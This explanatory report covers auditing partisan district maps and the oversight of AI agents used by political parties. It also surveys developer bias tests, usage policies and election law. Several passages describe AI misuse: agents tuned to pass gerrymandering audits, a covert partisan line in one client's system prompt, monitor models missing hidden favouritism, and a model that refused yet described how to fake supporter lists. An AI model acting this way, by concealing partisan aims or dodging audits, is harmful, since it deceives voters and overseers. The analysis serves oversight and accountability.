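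A party could also target state legislatures that draw the maps, aiming its bots at the few districts that will decide who controls the chamber. But if 1 percent of voters replied in a district of 40,000, the bots would have only 400 conversations. Even at the 7.2-point effect seen for Poilievre, those conversations would bring in fewer than 30 votes. That is enough to decide a near-tie, which does happen, and a party that won the chamber this way could then draw districts that keep it in power for the rest of the decade.

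## How can a map drawn for partisan advantage be detected?

A state has to publish its district map before holding an election under it, so anyone with some past election results can check the map for partisan bias. They don't need to know who drew it, so Florida's refusal to name its mapmakers could not prevent this check. The method is the same whether the map came from a consultant, a language-model agent or both.

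Experts compare a map with others that the same state could lawfully have drawn. A party that wins 60 percent of the seats with half of the vote may have gerrymandered, or its rival's supporters may live close together in a few cities, and an election result alone can't show which. Other states' maps and the state's own old map are poor guides, because laws and geography differ between states and people move over time.

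### Comparing a map with thousands of others

The best-known free ensembles (sets of computer-drawn maps used for such comparisons) come from the ALARM Project (Algorithm-Assisted Redistricting Methodology), a group of political scientists that began at Harvard. McCartan, Kenny and colleagues (2022) explain in *Simulated redistricting plans for the analysis and evaluation of redistricting* how the project made 5,000 congressional maps for each state. Their main example is Georgia, which has 14 districts.

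1. **Set the legal constraints.** Georgia's guidelines call for connected, compact districts with equal populations that keep counties and towns whole where possible. Some constraints are hard, which means that no map may break them. Every district must be connected and within 0.5 percent of equal population, or about 3,800 people, and there is a limit on split counties and towns. Others are soft, so the program favours maps that meet them but allows exceptions. The soft constraints cover compactness and the number of districts in which Black voters can elect their preferred candidates.
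2. **Sample the maps.** The project uses SMC, one of the programs from the Agentmandering comparison. It drew 20,000 maps of Georgia. The researchers compared two separate runs to check that they gave similar results, then kept 5,000 maps at random.
3. **Compute the expected seats.** Only now do votes come in. The analyst adds up past votes in each new district, using statewide races such as those for president and governor because every voter had the same choice of candidates. If Democrats carried a district in three of five past elections, for example, it might count as 0.6 of a Democratic seat.
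4. **Locate the enacted map.** Suppose that Republicans can expect 9.1 seats on the enacted map, and only 25 of the 5,000 sampled maps give them as many. The enacted map is then more favourable to Republicans than 99.5 percent of the ensemble.

That last figure means that a neutral process would rarely produce such a map, not that there is a 99.5 percent chance the mapmaker cheated. A test that fails the most extreme 5 percent of maps will fail one in twenty maps drawn with no partisan aim. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the advantage, because a small departure from the usual result can be extremely rare if nearly all neutral maps give the same result.

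An audit can also miss a real gerrymander. *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025) examined this risk by running maps built to be biased through a related test, which compares a map with slightly altered versions of itself. The test's ability to detect these maps was fairly stable across parties and election years.

Ensembles can also be used to compare many states on the same scale. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (2022) used the ALARM maps to study the districts drawn after the 2020 census. It found that the parties' gains from gerrymandering in different states mostly offset each other, but that gerrymandering made elections less competitive.

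### How the settings change the answer

Every ensemble depends on how its makers interpret the law. Georgia's guidelines tell mapmakers to avoid unnecessarily putting two sitting members in the same district, but the ALARM maps were generated without this rule. A Georgia map could therefore look unusual because it lawfully protected incumbents of both parties.

An ensemble can also match the map under examination too closely. The ALARM researchers try to make their simulated maps match each enacted map on choices the law leaves open, such as how many counties to split. This respects the legislature's right to make those choices. But if a legislature split counties to crack the other party's voters, a baseline with as many splits may make the map look normal.

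The results also depend on the sampler. Tapp and colleagues found that ReCom's county rule helped different parties in different states. A sampler can also get stuck and return many near-copies of a few maps, so a set of 50,000 maps may contain much less information than its size suggests. McCartan and colleagues compare separate runs to check for this.

### Scores for a single map

A score is much simpler to produce than an ensemble because it needs only the votes in each district. Many scores are based on partisan symmetry, the principle that supporters of both parties should find it equally easy to turn votes into seats.

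The two example maps from the discussion of Agentmandering each divide 300 Blue and 200 Red voters into five districts. On map G, the gerrymander, Blue wins two seats with 60 percent of the vote. If 20 voters in every district switched from Blue to Red, Red would have 60 percent of the vote and win three seats. The same vote share wins Red one more seat than it wins Blue, so the map is not symmetric.

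Partisan bias, which Palmer and colleagues used to judge their protocol, applies the same idea to a tied election. Moving ten voters per district from Blue to Red makes the statewide vote equal. On map N, each party then wins two seats and the fifth is a tie, so the result is symmetric. On map G, Red wins three seats to Blue's two.

The efficiency gap, devised by Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee, compares how many votes each party wastes. Ratliff and colleagues give the usual definition. All votes for a losing candidate are wasted, as are a winner's votes beyond half of those cast in the district. The gap is

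(Blue's wasted votes − Red's wasted votes) ÷ all votes

A positive result favours Red. The table applies the formula to both maps.

| | Blue's wasted votes | Red's wasted votes | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map N | 30 + 20 + 10 + 45 + 45 = 150 | 20 + 30 + 40 + 5 + 5 = 100 | 10% in Red's favour |
| Map G | 50 + 50 + 34 + 33 + 33 = 200 | 0 + 0 + 16 + 17 + 17 = 50 | 30% in Red's favour |

The efficiency gap correctly ranks G as worse than N, unlike the Unfairness score of Li and colleagues. But it also shows a sizeable tilt towards Red in map N, where Blue has 60 percent of both the votes and the seats. This is because, when turnout is equal, the gap is zero only if a party's lead in seats is twice its lead in votes. With 60 percent of the vote, Blue would need 70 percent of the seats for a gap of zero, or three and a half out of five. If it won four, the gap would be 10 percent in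 Blue's favour.

So no map of this state can have a gap below 10 percent. Stephanopoulos and McGhee considered a map suspect at 8 percent, and a law that enforced this limit would forbid every possible map of the state, including the proportional one.

Massachusetts, where Republican voters are too evenly spread to win a seat, has much the same problem in practice. None of the 5,000 random congressional maps that Ratliff and colleagues generated there met the 8 percent limit. The Republicans' lack of seats therefore proves nothing about the mapmakers' intentions. It may still be unfair to the third of voters who support the party. But every map in an ensemble uses single-member districts and the state's existing geography, so correcting this kind of unfairness would require changing the electoral system.

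A fixed limit can also fail to catch maps drawn for partisan advantage. In Texas, which had 36 seats in their data, Ratliff and colleagues found a map that gave Republicans 30 seats and still met the 8 percent limit. For the lower house of Pennsylvania's legislature, they found a map that had as many Democratic seats as their search could produce, yet looked acceptable on all four of the scores they studied. They also found that, within an ensemble, none of the four scores did much better than counting the districts each party wins.

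### The Utah ruling

In 2018 Utah's voters approved Proposition 4, which bans maps that purposefully or unduly favour a party. The legislature repealed it two years later and then drew its own congressional map. In August 2025 a state judge, Dianna Gibson, ruled that the repeal and the map were unconstitutional, and in October the legislature passed a replacement, Map C.

Gibson's *Ruling and Order* (November 2025) also blocked Map C. Gibson found that the map was more Republican than over 99 percent of the maps expected from a process without political considerations.

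That figure came from 10,000 maps that Jowei Chen, a political scientist who testified for the voters and civic groups that had sued, generated with a computer program. The program followed the criteria in Proposition 4 in order of priority. On 9,993 of the maps, one of the state's four districts leaned Democratic, usually in northern Salt Lake County. Map C divided that area between two districts, and even its least Republican district was 56 percent Republican. Another expert calculated that Map C had an efficiency gap of 11.7 percent in the Republicans' favour, while the gaps for the plaintiffs' proposed maps were close to zero.

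The court heard about three other sources of simulated maps, and they gave very different pictures of what is normal in Utah.

| Source | Maps | Maps with a Democratic-leaning district | Treatment of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, for the plaintiffs | 10,000 | 99.9% | As few county divisions as possible |
| Sean Trende, for the legislature (main set) | 100,000 | about 60% | Ignored the borders of several large counties |
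| Michael Barber, for the legislature | 50,000 | about 50% | Could split Salt Lake County freely |
| ALARM Project | 6,000 | 45% | Followed the law that replaced Proposition 4 |

A map with no Democratic seat would be entirely ordinary if judged by the last of these. Gibson rejected the ALARM maps because they followed the wrong law, which among other things favoured keeping the cores of old districts. The ensemble was reasonable when it was produced in 2021, but the rules had since changed.

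The other two had more basic faults. Nearly half of the maps in Trende's main set contained a district in separate pieces. Barber's program did not count Salt Lake County, where most of Utah's Democrats live, as a county, so it could reduce splits in other counties by splitting Salt Lake County instead. Only 14,668 of Barber's 50,000 maps were distinct, and one map appeared 113 times in a row.

Chen also took Trende's maps and kept only those that divided counties four times or fewer. Map C was an outlier among these too, so the case did not rest entirely on trusting Chen's program over three others. The closer the legislature's own simulations came to meeting the law's requirements, the closer their results were to Chen's. This pattern is better evidence than the 99 percent figure alone.

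Gibson relied on both statistics and evidence of how the map was drawn to find that it was meant to help Republicans. Trende, the analyst whose estimates of the 2026 seat changes appear earlier, had drawn Map C by hand with each precinct's political leaning on the screen. Gibson replaced it with a map that the plaintiffs had made by slightly adjusting one of Chen's 10,000 maps. A Republican challenge to the new map failed in February 2026, according to JURIST's *Republican led Utah redistricting challenge fails, giving Democrats a 2026 edge* (2026).

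### A legal test that favoured the outlier

On the day it passed Map C, Utah's legislature also passed a law on how to detect gerrymandering. The law required a congressional map to show no partisan bias, meaning that each party would win exactly two of the four seats in a hypothetical tied election. Map C met this requirement, but only 11 of Chen's 10,000 neutral maps did. Only seven of the 10,000 had no Democratic-leaning district, and six of those seven met the requirement.

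The reason is that Democrats are a small minority in Utah and live close together. To give them two seats in a tied election, a mapmaker has to spread them over two districts, and in a normal election they then lose both. Scholars call this the Utah paradox. The legislature did not apply the test to its own districts, which would have failed. Gibson blocked the law, partly because a tied election was so far from Utah's actual results. Democrats had not won a majority of the state's congressional vote for 35 years.

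A year later, they came very close. *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat* (Schott, 2026) applied the votes from November 2026 to several maps. The table shows the winning party's percentage-point margin in each district.

| District | The court's map | The legislature's 2021 map | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D+44.7 | D+2.8 | R+7.2 |
| 2 | R+7.1 | D+3.0 | D+17.3 |
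| 3 | R+20.8 | R+1.0 | D+16.6 |
| 4 | R+13.9 | R+2.6 | R+26.6 |
| Democratic seats | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The four margins on each map average less than one point, so the parties' statewide totals must have been nearly equal. Map C would have split the seats evenly in this election, as the legislature's test implied, whereas the court's map gave Republicans three of the four.

Map C may still have been unfair to Democrats. They would have won none of its districts in any of the past elections that the court considered, and a map that shuts a party out in ordinary years can still give it extra seats in a landslide. Schott's figures also assume that people would have voted the same way with different candidates on the ballot. But the figures show how much an audit's result depends on which elections it uses, since an expert who used only the 2026 votes would have called Map C generous to Democrats.

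### Who can act on the evidence?

In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, so a federal judge cannot strike down a map just because it favours one party, however strong the statistical evidence.

The Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the April decision that narrowed the Voting Rights Act, treats partisan advantage as a permissible aim, like compactness. People who claim that a map dilutes minority votes must now rule out politics as the explanation. If they offer an alternative map, they must draw it without using race as a criterion, and it must meet the state's political goals as well as the state's map does. For example, if the state wanted a certain number of safe Republican seats, the alternative must provide them. The majority reasoned that modern computers make such a map easy to find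 if one exists.

*Callais* changes the role of an audit in federal court. An ensemble can reveal a partisan aim only if its maps are drawn without one, but the comparison maps now have to share the state's partisan aim. A state accused of racial discrimination may even welcome proof that its map is a partisan outlier, because this gives it a nonracial explanation for the lines. Where race and party are closely linked, the same map could be both a partisan outlier and racially discriminatory.

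Mark Gaber, a lawyer who brings redistricting cases, told Wang that a claim of partisan gerrymandering depends on whether the state's constitution or statutes forbid it. Utah had a ban because its voters approved one. Florida has one too, but the judge there wanted more proof of intent. In Oregon, Democrats adopted a map in 2021 that also looks suspicious, though lawsuits against it failed. *Projective Averages for Summarizing Redistricting Ensembles* (2024) compared the map with 5,000 ALARM maps and found that the Democratic vote share in most districts was unusually high or low, in a pattern that suggests packed Republican voters.

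The security of a state ban on gerrymandering depends on the courts that enforce it and the procedure for repealing it. Utah's legislature tried first to repeal Proposition 4 and then to redefine it. A 2024 decision by the state's supreme court was an obstacle to both attempts, because the court held that legislators may not undermine a government reform passed by voters unless they have a compelling reason. In a state without such protection, the majority could have passed the new test by an ordinary vote and then drawn a map that met it. These questions will come up again soon, since The New Republic's *Gerrymandering Is Only Going to Get Worse* reports that states run by each party plan to take up redistricting before the 2028 election.

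### Could an agent design a map to pass?

A party that knows the threshold can draw maps to meet it. Before Utah's legislature chose Map C, Trende gave legislators at least ten maps, each with a sheet showing whether it passed the partisan bias test and fell within the middle 95 percent of several ensembles. All the maps passed the bias test. A partisan agent could run the same checks on 100,000 maps overnight and, of those that passed, keep the one that helped its party most. Under a rule that accepts the middle 95 percent, that map could favour the party more than 97 percent of neutral maps do.

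Such a limit still rules out the most extreme maps. Auditors can also look at several maps together. Suppose one party draws maps in ten states, and each is more favourable to it than 90 percent of that state's ensemble. Every map would pass on its own, but the chance that ten neutral mapmakers would all produce such maps is one in ten billion. No state court would have all ten cases before it, though, so this evidence may be more useful to journalists and voters than to judges.

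Using several measures makes it harder to design a map around any one of them. Barber, though testifying for Utah's legislature, recommended using several and comparing the results as a whole with those of a neutral ensemble. But a determined search can sometimes find a partisan map that satisfies several measures, as the Pennsylvania map did with four scores. More tests also produce more false alarms. If a neutral map has a 5 percent chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 23 percent chance of failing at least one. The true figure would be lower because real measures overlap, but a court would still do better to weigh the results together than to reject a map for failing one test.

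Another possible defence is to keep the test elections secret until the parties have submitted their maps, so that an agent could not tailor its map to one set of results. The protection would be modest, because every past election is public and an agent can prepare for all of them. Chen's index of voting in Utah already combined 17 statewide contests. Secrecy also makes it harder for honest mapmakers to know whether they are obeying the law. It might be fairer to announce the general method in advance but draw the ensemble and choose the weight of each election after the maps are submitted.

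Auditors should test maps under conditions that have not occurred yet. They could shift the vote by a few points in each direction and find how large a majority of the vote the opposition would need to win most of the seats. For judging entrenchment, this threshold matters more than the expected result in an average year. The Utah figures suggest testing a wide range of shifts.

Rival experts are probably the best protection against a rigged audit. In Utah, the disconnected districts and the repeated maps were found because each side could examine the other's simulations. Experts can also test a lawful-sounding excuse by trying to meet the same goal with different lines. One of the plaintiffs' experts started from Map C and easily removed its extra county division and two of its three split towns, so keeping places whole could not explain those lines.

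This kind of scrutiny takes money and time. The ALARM maps make a first check free, but only for congressional districts, not for county commissions or school boards. An opposition group could use its own agent to set up the sampler and look for mistakes, if someone who knows the local law checks the settings.

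## What can tests, records and rules for the agents themselves add?

Anyone can audit a finished map without knowing who or what drew it. Most of a partisan agent's work can't be audited this way. Nobody can generate 5,000 neutral coalition agreements to compare with a real one, and a campaign bot's chats with voters are private. Even with maps, a court may want proof of what the mapmakers intended, as the Florida judge did. In these cases, an auditor has to examine the agent itself and the people who instructed it.

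### Swapping the parties

A mirrored test runs the same case twice with the parties' positions exchanged, to see whether an agent serves both equally. It could work like this:

1. The auditor writes a case with a clear score, such as 100 points to divide, and gives each party a number of votes, a secret minimum and a deadline.
2. The agent negotiates for Blue against a fixed opponent, and the auditor records how many points it gains.
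3. The auditor exchanges the parties' labels, data and bargaining positions, so that the agent now represents Red in exactly the situation Blue was in, and runs the case again.
4. The auditor repeats this with many different cases, subtracts Red's gain from Blue's in each pair, and averages the differences.

If the test swaps the parties completely, the agent faces the same problem both times, with only the party's name changed. A second language model playing the opponent might concede more easily to one party, creating a gap that the agent under test didn't cause. A simple program that accepts or rejects offers by fixed rules avoids this.

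In an invented example, an auditor runs 200 pairs, and the agent gains an average of 54 points for Blue and 51 for Red. The difference varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, so the standard error of the average difference is 15/√200, or about 1.06. The 95 percent confidence interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.06, or 0.9 to 5.1 points. Since this excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 pairs, the interval would have run from about −4 to 10, and the auditor could have concluded very little. Measuring the gap to within one point either way would take about 860 pairs, which is practical if a game takes a minute or two.

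The gap could come from unequal skill or unequal willingness to bargain, and the transcripts can help separate the two. Suppose the agent refused to bargain in ten of Red's 200 runs and gained nothing in those. Its average in the other 190 would be 53.7 points, almost the same as Blue's. Refusals, which a different prompt might fix, would then explain most of the gap, rather than weak negotiating.

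In redistricting, the auditor can swap the Red and Blue votes, keep the geography the same, and count the seats each party wins. The places should have invented names, because a model that recognises Houston may still rely on what it has learned about how the city votes. Coalition talks are harder to test this way. A complete swap might have a green party demanding new coal mines, and the agent might argue badly because the role makes no sense. The auditor could instead let each party keep its programme and swap only the votes, minimum terms and deadlines. That is more realistic, but a gap in the results might then mean only that one programme is easier for other parties to accept.

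A mirrored test can easily miss a private instruction in one deployment. Suppose a company sells the same agent to both parties and adds a line to Red's system prompt telling the agent to concede on electoral rules after the second round. Testing the underlying model or Blue's copy would not reveal this instruction. The auditor needs to test Red's copy with its system prompt and include cases about electoral rules.

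An agent that would draw an equally extreme gerrymander for whichever party hired it would pass the test perfectly, because the average difference between the parties would be zero. The test protects the agent's clients from unequal service, but what the agent does for them could still harm voters.

### What the developers' bias tests measure

The published test most similar to a mirrored test is in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help with opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally deep, engaged and well supported. A pair would score low if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

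| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic regards the top four models as similar. It used Claude to grade answers from its own models, but when GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human graders agreed in only 85 percent of cases in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that did not do what the user had asked. The settings may also have affected the ranking, since GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the other models had one.

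Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reported 98.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The newer model also refused 2.1 percent of the political requests, down from 5.1 percent. Much of the improvement came from requests to persuade the user of a position, the part of the test most like a partisan agent's work.

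OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of a different kind. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal version to an emotionally charged conservative one. A grader model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
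- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias, though most ChatGPT conversations had nothing to do with politics. Bernard (2026) still cited this test for OpenAI when he compared the companies' election plans in June in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

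The tests from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly measure whether a chatbot treats its users fairly. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only if the user has not asked for it, so that part of its test largely doesn't apply to an agent whose system prompt tells it to serve one party. Anthropic also measures how often a model mentions opposing views, which Claude Opus 4.1 did in 46 percent of its answers. A voter may welcome that, but a party would not want its negotiator to volunteer the other side's best arguments.

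Anthropic's paired tests include persuasive writing for both sides, so a low score would be a warning to the disadvantaged party. But each test covers only a single reply to a short request. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still concede sooner when bargaining for one of them. Anthropic also notes that customers who build on its models need not follow its even-handedness standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. A developer's published score therefore describes the model before a party has given it any instructions.

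### What an auditor would need to see

To judge one real deployment, an auditor needs its records. The most useful would be these:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| System prompts and every change to them | The goals and limits someone gave the agent |
| Model version, fine-tuning data and settings | Whether a later test uses the same agent |
| All candidate maps, clauses or offers | Whether the list of options already favoured one party |
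| Rejected drafts | Whether the party passed over a fairer option that met its stated aims |
| Data and tools the agent used | Whether partisan data entered a supposedly neutral choice |
| Human approvals, with times | Who committed the party, and how long they spent on the decision |

Rejected drafts may be the most revealing records. Suppose a legislature says it split a county to keep a river valley in one district. If an earlier draft kept both the county and the valley whole but gave the majority party one fewer seat, the explanation looks weak. Approval times matter because a person who approved two hundred pages in four minutes cannot have read them. In coalition talks, records of the parties' opening positions would also let an auditor trace each clause to its source.

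An agent could leave better evidence than a human consultant does, because someone has to write its goal down or train it into the model, whereas a party leader can instruct a consultant in an unrecorded conversation. The agent's explanations of its actions deserve less trust than its instructions, since the party may have told it to give respectable reasons. If auditors use another model to read the thousands of pages of records, that model may miss hidden favouritism, as Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) found in *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents*.

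Parties also have good reasons to keep some records secret for a while, because they can't bargain well if the other side can read their minimum demands. A party could store its records privately and give an election office a digital fingerprint of them each day. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a court later ordered the party to hand over the records, the court could use the fingerprints to check whether they were the originals. This check would not reveal whether the party had a second agent running somewhere else.

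### The Ohio emails

Human mapmakers have left records of this kind. After Ohio's Republicans redrew the state's districts in 2011, the Ohio Campaign for Accountable Redistricting, a project of two civic groups, used public-records requests to obtain the mapmakers' emails and files. Its December 2011 report was later filed in a lawsuit and appears in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Exhibits to Complaint* (2021).

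In public, officials had talked about fair and constitutional districts. They had released pictures of the maps, legal descriptions and population figures, but no forecasts of how each district would vote. The files showed that the mapmakers had made these forecasts and expected Republicans to win 12 of the 16 congressional seats. The officials had also considered holding the finished congressional map "in the can" for weeks before the legislature returned. The state's House of Representatives passed the map within 48 hours of its introduction.

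The emails also revealed motives. ProPublica quotes one from Ray DiRossi, who helped draw the maps, about changes to state legislative districts where campaigns had been expensive: "Hopefully saving millions over the coming years". The emails also disclosed the late request to move Timken's headquarters, described earlier. After the mapmakers made that change, an aide to John Boehner thanked them and called it "Very important to someone important to us all". To help a colleague who was looking for Republican voters, a state senator sent DiRossi a list of more than 80 streets where she had received a good response.

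A spokesman for the Ohio House told ProPublica that the process had been fully transparent and that campaign contributions had not influenced the lines. He also pointed out that the campaign spending figures had circulated after the maps were finished, so they could not have affected the lines. That is a fair point, but DiRossi's reply is still good evidence of what one of the mapmakers thought he had achieved. If an agent had drawn the maps, the request about Timken might have been a line in a prompt, and the auditor would want to see it alongside the map the agent produced in response.

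The emails came out too late to stop the map. Ohio sent 12 Republicans and four Democrats to the House in every election from 2012 to 2020. In May 2019 a federal court struck the map down, partly on evidence about how it was drawn, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Rucho* the following month meant the ruling could not stand.

### How privilege and contractors keep records hidden

More than two months after requesting records, the Ohio campaign was still waiting for many of them. The records it did receive describe careful efforts to avoid leaving records. A 2010 Republican National Committee training session on redistricting had the theme "Keep it secret, keep it safe". Ohio's officials spent $9,600 to rent a hotel room as an office for three months, and seem to have called it the "bunker".

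The two people who drew the maps were not state employees while they did most of the work. Each received $105,000 of public money through a private company. This arrangement hid the payments, and it can also hide documents, because public-records laws mainly cover what public bodies hold. Whether those laws also cover a contractor's files depends on the state and the contract. The Intercept (2019) obtained over 70,000 documents, maps and emails from backups of the hard drives of Thomas Hofeller, a Republican redistricting strategist, after his death, but auditors can't count on finding such a source.

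Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, can also keep records private. Ohio's mapmakers worked with Mark Braden, a Washington lawyer, and the House majority's counsel cited the privilege in refusing to release their communications. The campaign argued that Braden also helped with strategy, since he was named as the author of one of the last three congressional plans. A party could make a similar claim of privilege if its law firm ran the agent. Courts would then have to separate prompts used to get legal advice from those used to gain seats.

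Legislative privilege may be the largest obstacle. It protects legislators, and often their staff, from having to testify or hand over documents about their legislative work. This is reasonable because legislators need to discuss ideas frankly without a hostile prosecutor or litigant reading every draft. The scope of the privilege varies between states, and between state and federal courts. A legislator's prompts to an agent about a bill look much like notes to an assistant, so a court might well protect them.

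Even with a stronger right of access, records can take so long to arrive that an election happens first. Ohio voters approved a more public process for congressional redistricting in 2018, with 75 percent in favour. During the next redistricting, three of the most senior figures in the Ohio House produced no documents for over five months after a records request, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State ex rel. Collin Marozzi v. Ohio House of Representatives*.

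More disclosure could also make people write less down. ProPublica reports that a Republican congressman who helped lead the party's redistricting effort had warned colleagues that whatever they said could be used in court. This is one reason to have the record-keeping requirement in place before anyone starts drawing maps. A state could require any public contract for an agent to give the state ownership of the agent's files, though this wouldn't cover a party that pays with its own money.

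### What the developers forbid

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see how customers use it and close their accounts. The largest developers have quite different rules about politics.

OpenAI's written rules are the strictest. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference. It defines campaigning as making or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A company that sold texting bots to candidates would break this rule if it ran them on OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* lets campaigns use its tools for "human-directed work", including planning and internal briefings. Bernard notes that this is looser than OpenAI's formal policy, which bans any use for political campaigning.

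Using an agent to prepare a party leader for coalition talks probably counts as permitted planning. It is less clear whether letting an agent bargain by itself would count as lobbying. The definition of campaigning doesn't mention district maps.

Anthropic used to ban most campaign and lobbying content but relaxed the rule in 2025. Its policy now focuses on deception and voter targeting. Its April 2026 update lists deceptive campaigns, fake digital content, voter fraud and misleading information about voting among the forbidden uses, but in its tests it treats requests for ordinary campaign content as legitimate. Google's general policy on generative AI also forbids deceptive claims about democratic processes but does not ban campaigning or lobbying as such. Bernard notes that Google's election statement does not discuss how the company prevents people from making deceptive political content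 with Gemini. He found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok.

Rules about illegitimate power address entrenchment more directly. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the model's intended values, tells it not to help people gain or keep power illegitimately. Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to courts and elections, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy. Ignoring a court ruling or postponing a required election would clearly fail these tests. A lawful gerrymander is harder to judge because a legislature may be entitled to pass it, even though it makes that legislature less accountable. The model would have to decide a question that American courts have disagreed about for decades. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, opposes using its models to erode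 participation in civic processes, but that principle is no easier to apply to a district map.

### Has anyone tested whether the rules work?

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests, which use 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. In the September results, Mythos 5.1 handled 99.67 percent of the harmful requests safely and refused none of the legitimate ones. In longer conversations with a persistent simulated user, it responded appropriately 90 percent of the time. In one conversation, the user repeatedly asked for a list of fake supporters, and the model kept refusing but described how someone could make one.

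In another test, Anthropic examined whether a model could run a whole social-media influence campaign by itself, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame social divisions. It used a version of Mythos 5.1 with less safety training to measure what the model could do. That version scored 29.5 out of 32 on the first task and 28.5 on the second. The fully trained version refused both. Claude also simulated the voters, so Anthropic considers it unproven that the campaigns would work on people.

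These tests measure how the model responds, not how often the company catches customers who break its rules. Anthropic says automated classifiers and an investigations team look for abuse, and OpenAI says violations can lead to account restrictions, but neither statement includes a detection rate for political misuse. The examples Anthropic describes concern deception, fraud and interference with voting. They don't include requests for the most partisan lawful map or for a clause that would keep small parties out of parliament, so a model could get a perfect score and still help with either.

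The results for the version with less safety training show how much depends on the safeguards a developer adds to a capable model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove those safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor the user's conversations or close their account. A licence may still forbid some uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for disinformation, but the company would have to discover a breach before it could enforce the licence.

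Cost is not a major obstacle for a party either, as the fine-tuning experiments described earlier show. But open models have one advantage for an auditor, which is that a court's expert can rerun the agent years later if the party has kept the exact files. A company may have withdrawn its hosted model by then.

### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating political agents directly. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. High-risk systems need human oversight and automatic logs, and the organisations that use them must normally keep those logs for at least six months. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

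The category excludes systems whose output people do not see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. It would therefore cover a bot that persuades voters, but probably not a party's private strategy adviser. It also seems to exclude an agent that bargains over a coalition agreement after the election, since that agent isn't meant to change anyone's vote. The case of an agent that picks district maps is less clear. The agent is meant to affect election results, but voters never see its output, only the map that a legislature later adopts.

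The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and identify their sponsor, and it limits the use of personal data to target them online. Those who target advertisements must also disclose whether they used AI to do so. The regulation covers messages that a party produces itself as well as those it pays for, so it could apply to a campaign bot's messages, although it is less clear how a label would work for each reply in a conversation. It does not cover an agent that only advises the party or exchanges offers with another party in private.

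American rules depend heavily on the state. More than half of the states have laws about deceptive AI-generated media in elections, mostly covering fake images, audio and video of candidates. Courts have blocked some of these laws on free-speech grounds. California and North Dakota require campaign bots to identify themselves to voters. None of these rules gives anyone access to a private agent's prompts. The Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write special rules for AI. Campaigns must report what they pay suppliers, so the public may learn which company provides an agent but not what the agent was told to do.

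Lobbying law has a similar gap. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays to make lobbying contacts, and a program is not an individual. A company that used an agent to write to members of Congress might still have to register because of the people it employs to lobby, but its reports would list general issues and spending, not the messages. The Act exempts officials who contact each other as part of their job, so two legislators' agents could negotiate a bill without any disclosure under it. The EU's register of lobbyists exempts political parties.

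These laws regulate agents that talk to voters most heavily and barely regulate those that help to write the rules. A law aimed at entrenchment could require the sponsors of a district map, an electoral rule or a change to the courts to file the instructions, drafts and approvals behind it before the legislature votes, whether a person, a sampling algorithm or a language model did the work. Because this duty would depend on the type of decision and not the technology, it would avoid disputes about what counts as an agent and would not affect ordinary bargaining over taxes and railways.

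The majority would usually have to pass such a law against its own interest, as with the redistricting protocols. Where state law already bans partisan maps, courts might be able to achieve part of the same result without a new law. Judges can often draw conclusions against a litigant who destroys relevant evidence. If a party deletes its agent's records after a lawsuit becomes likely, they could treat the missing prompts as a reason to doubt the party's account of its map.
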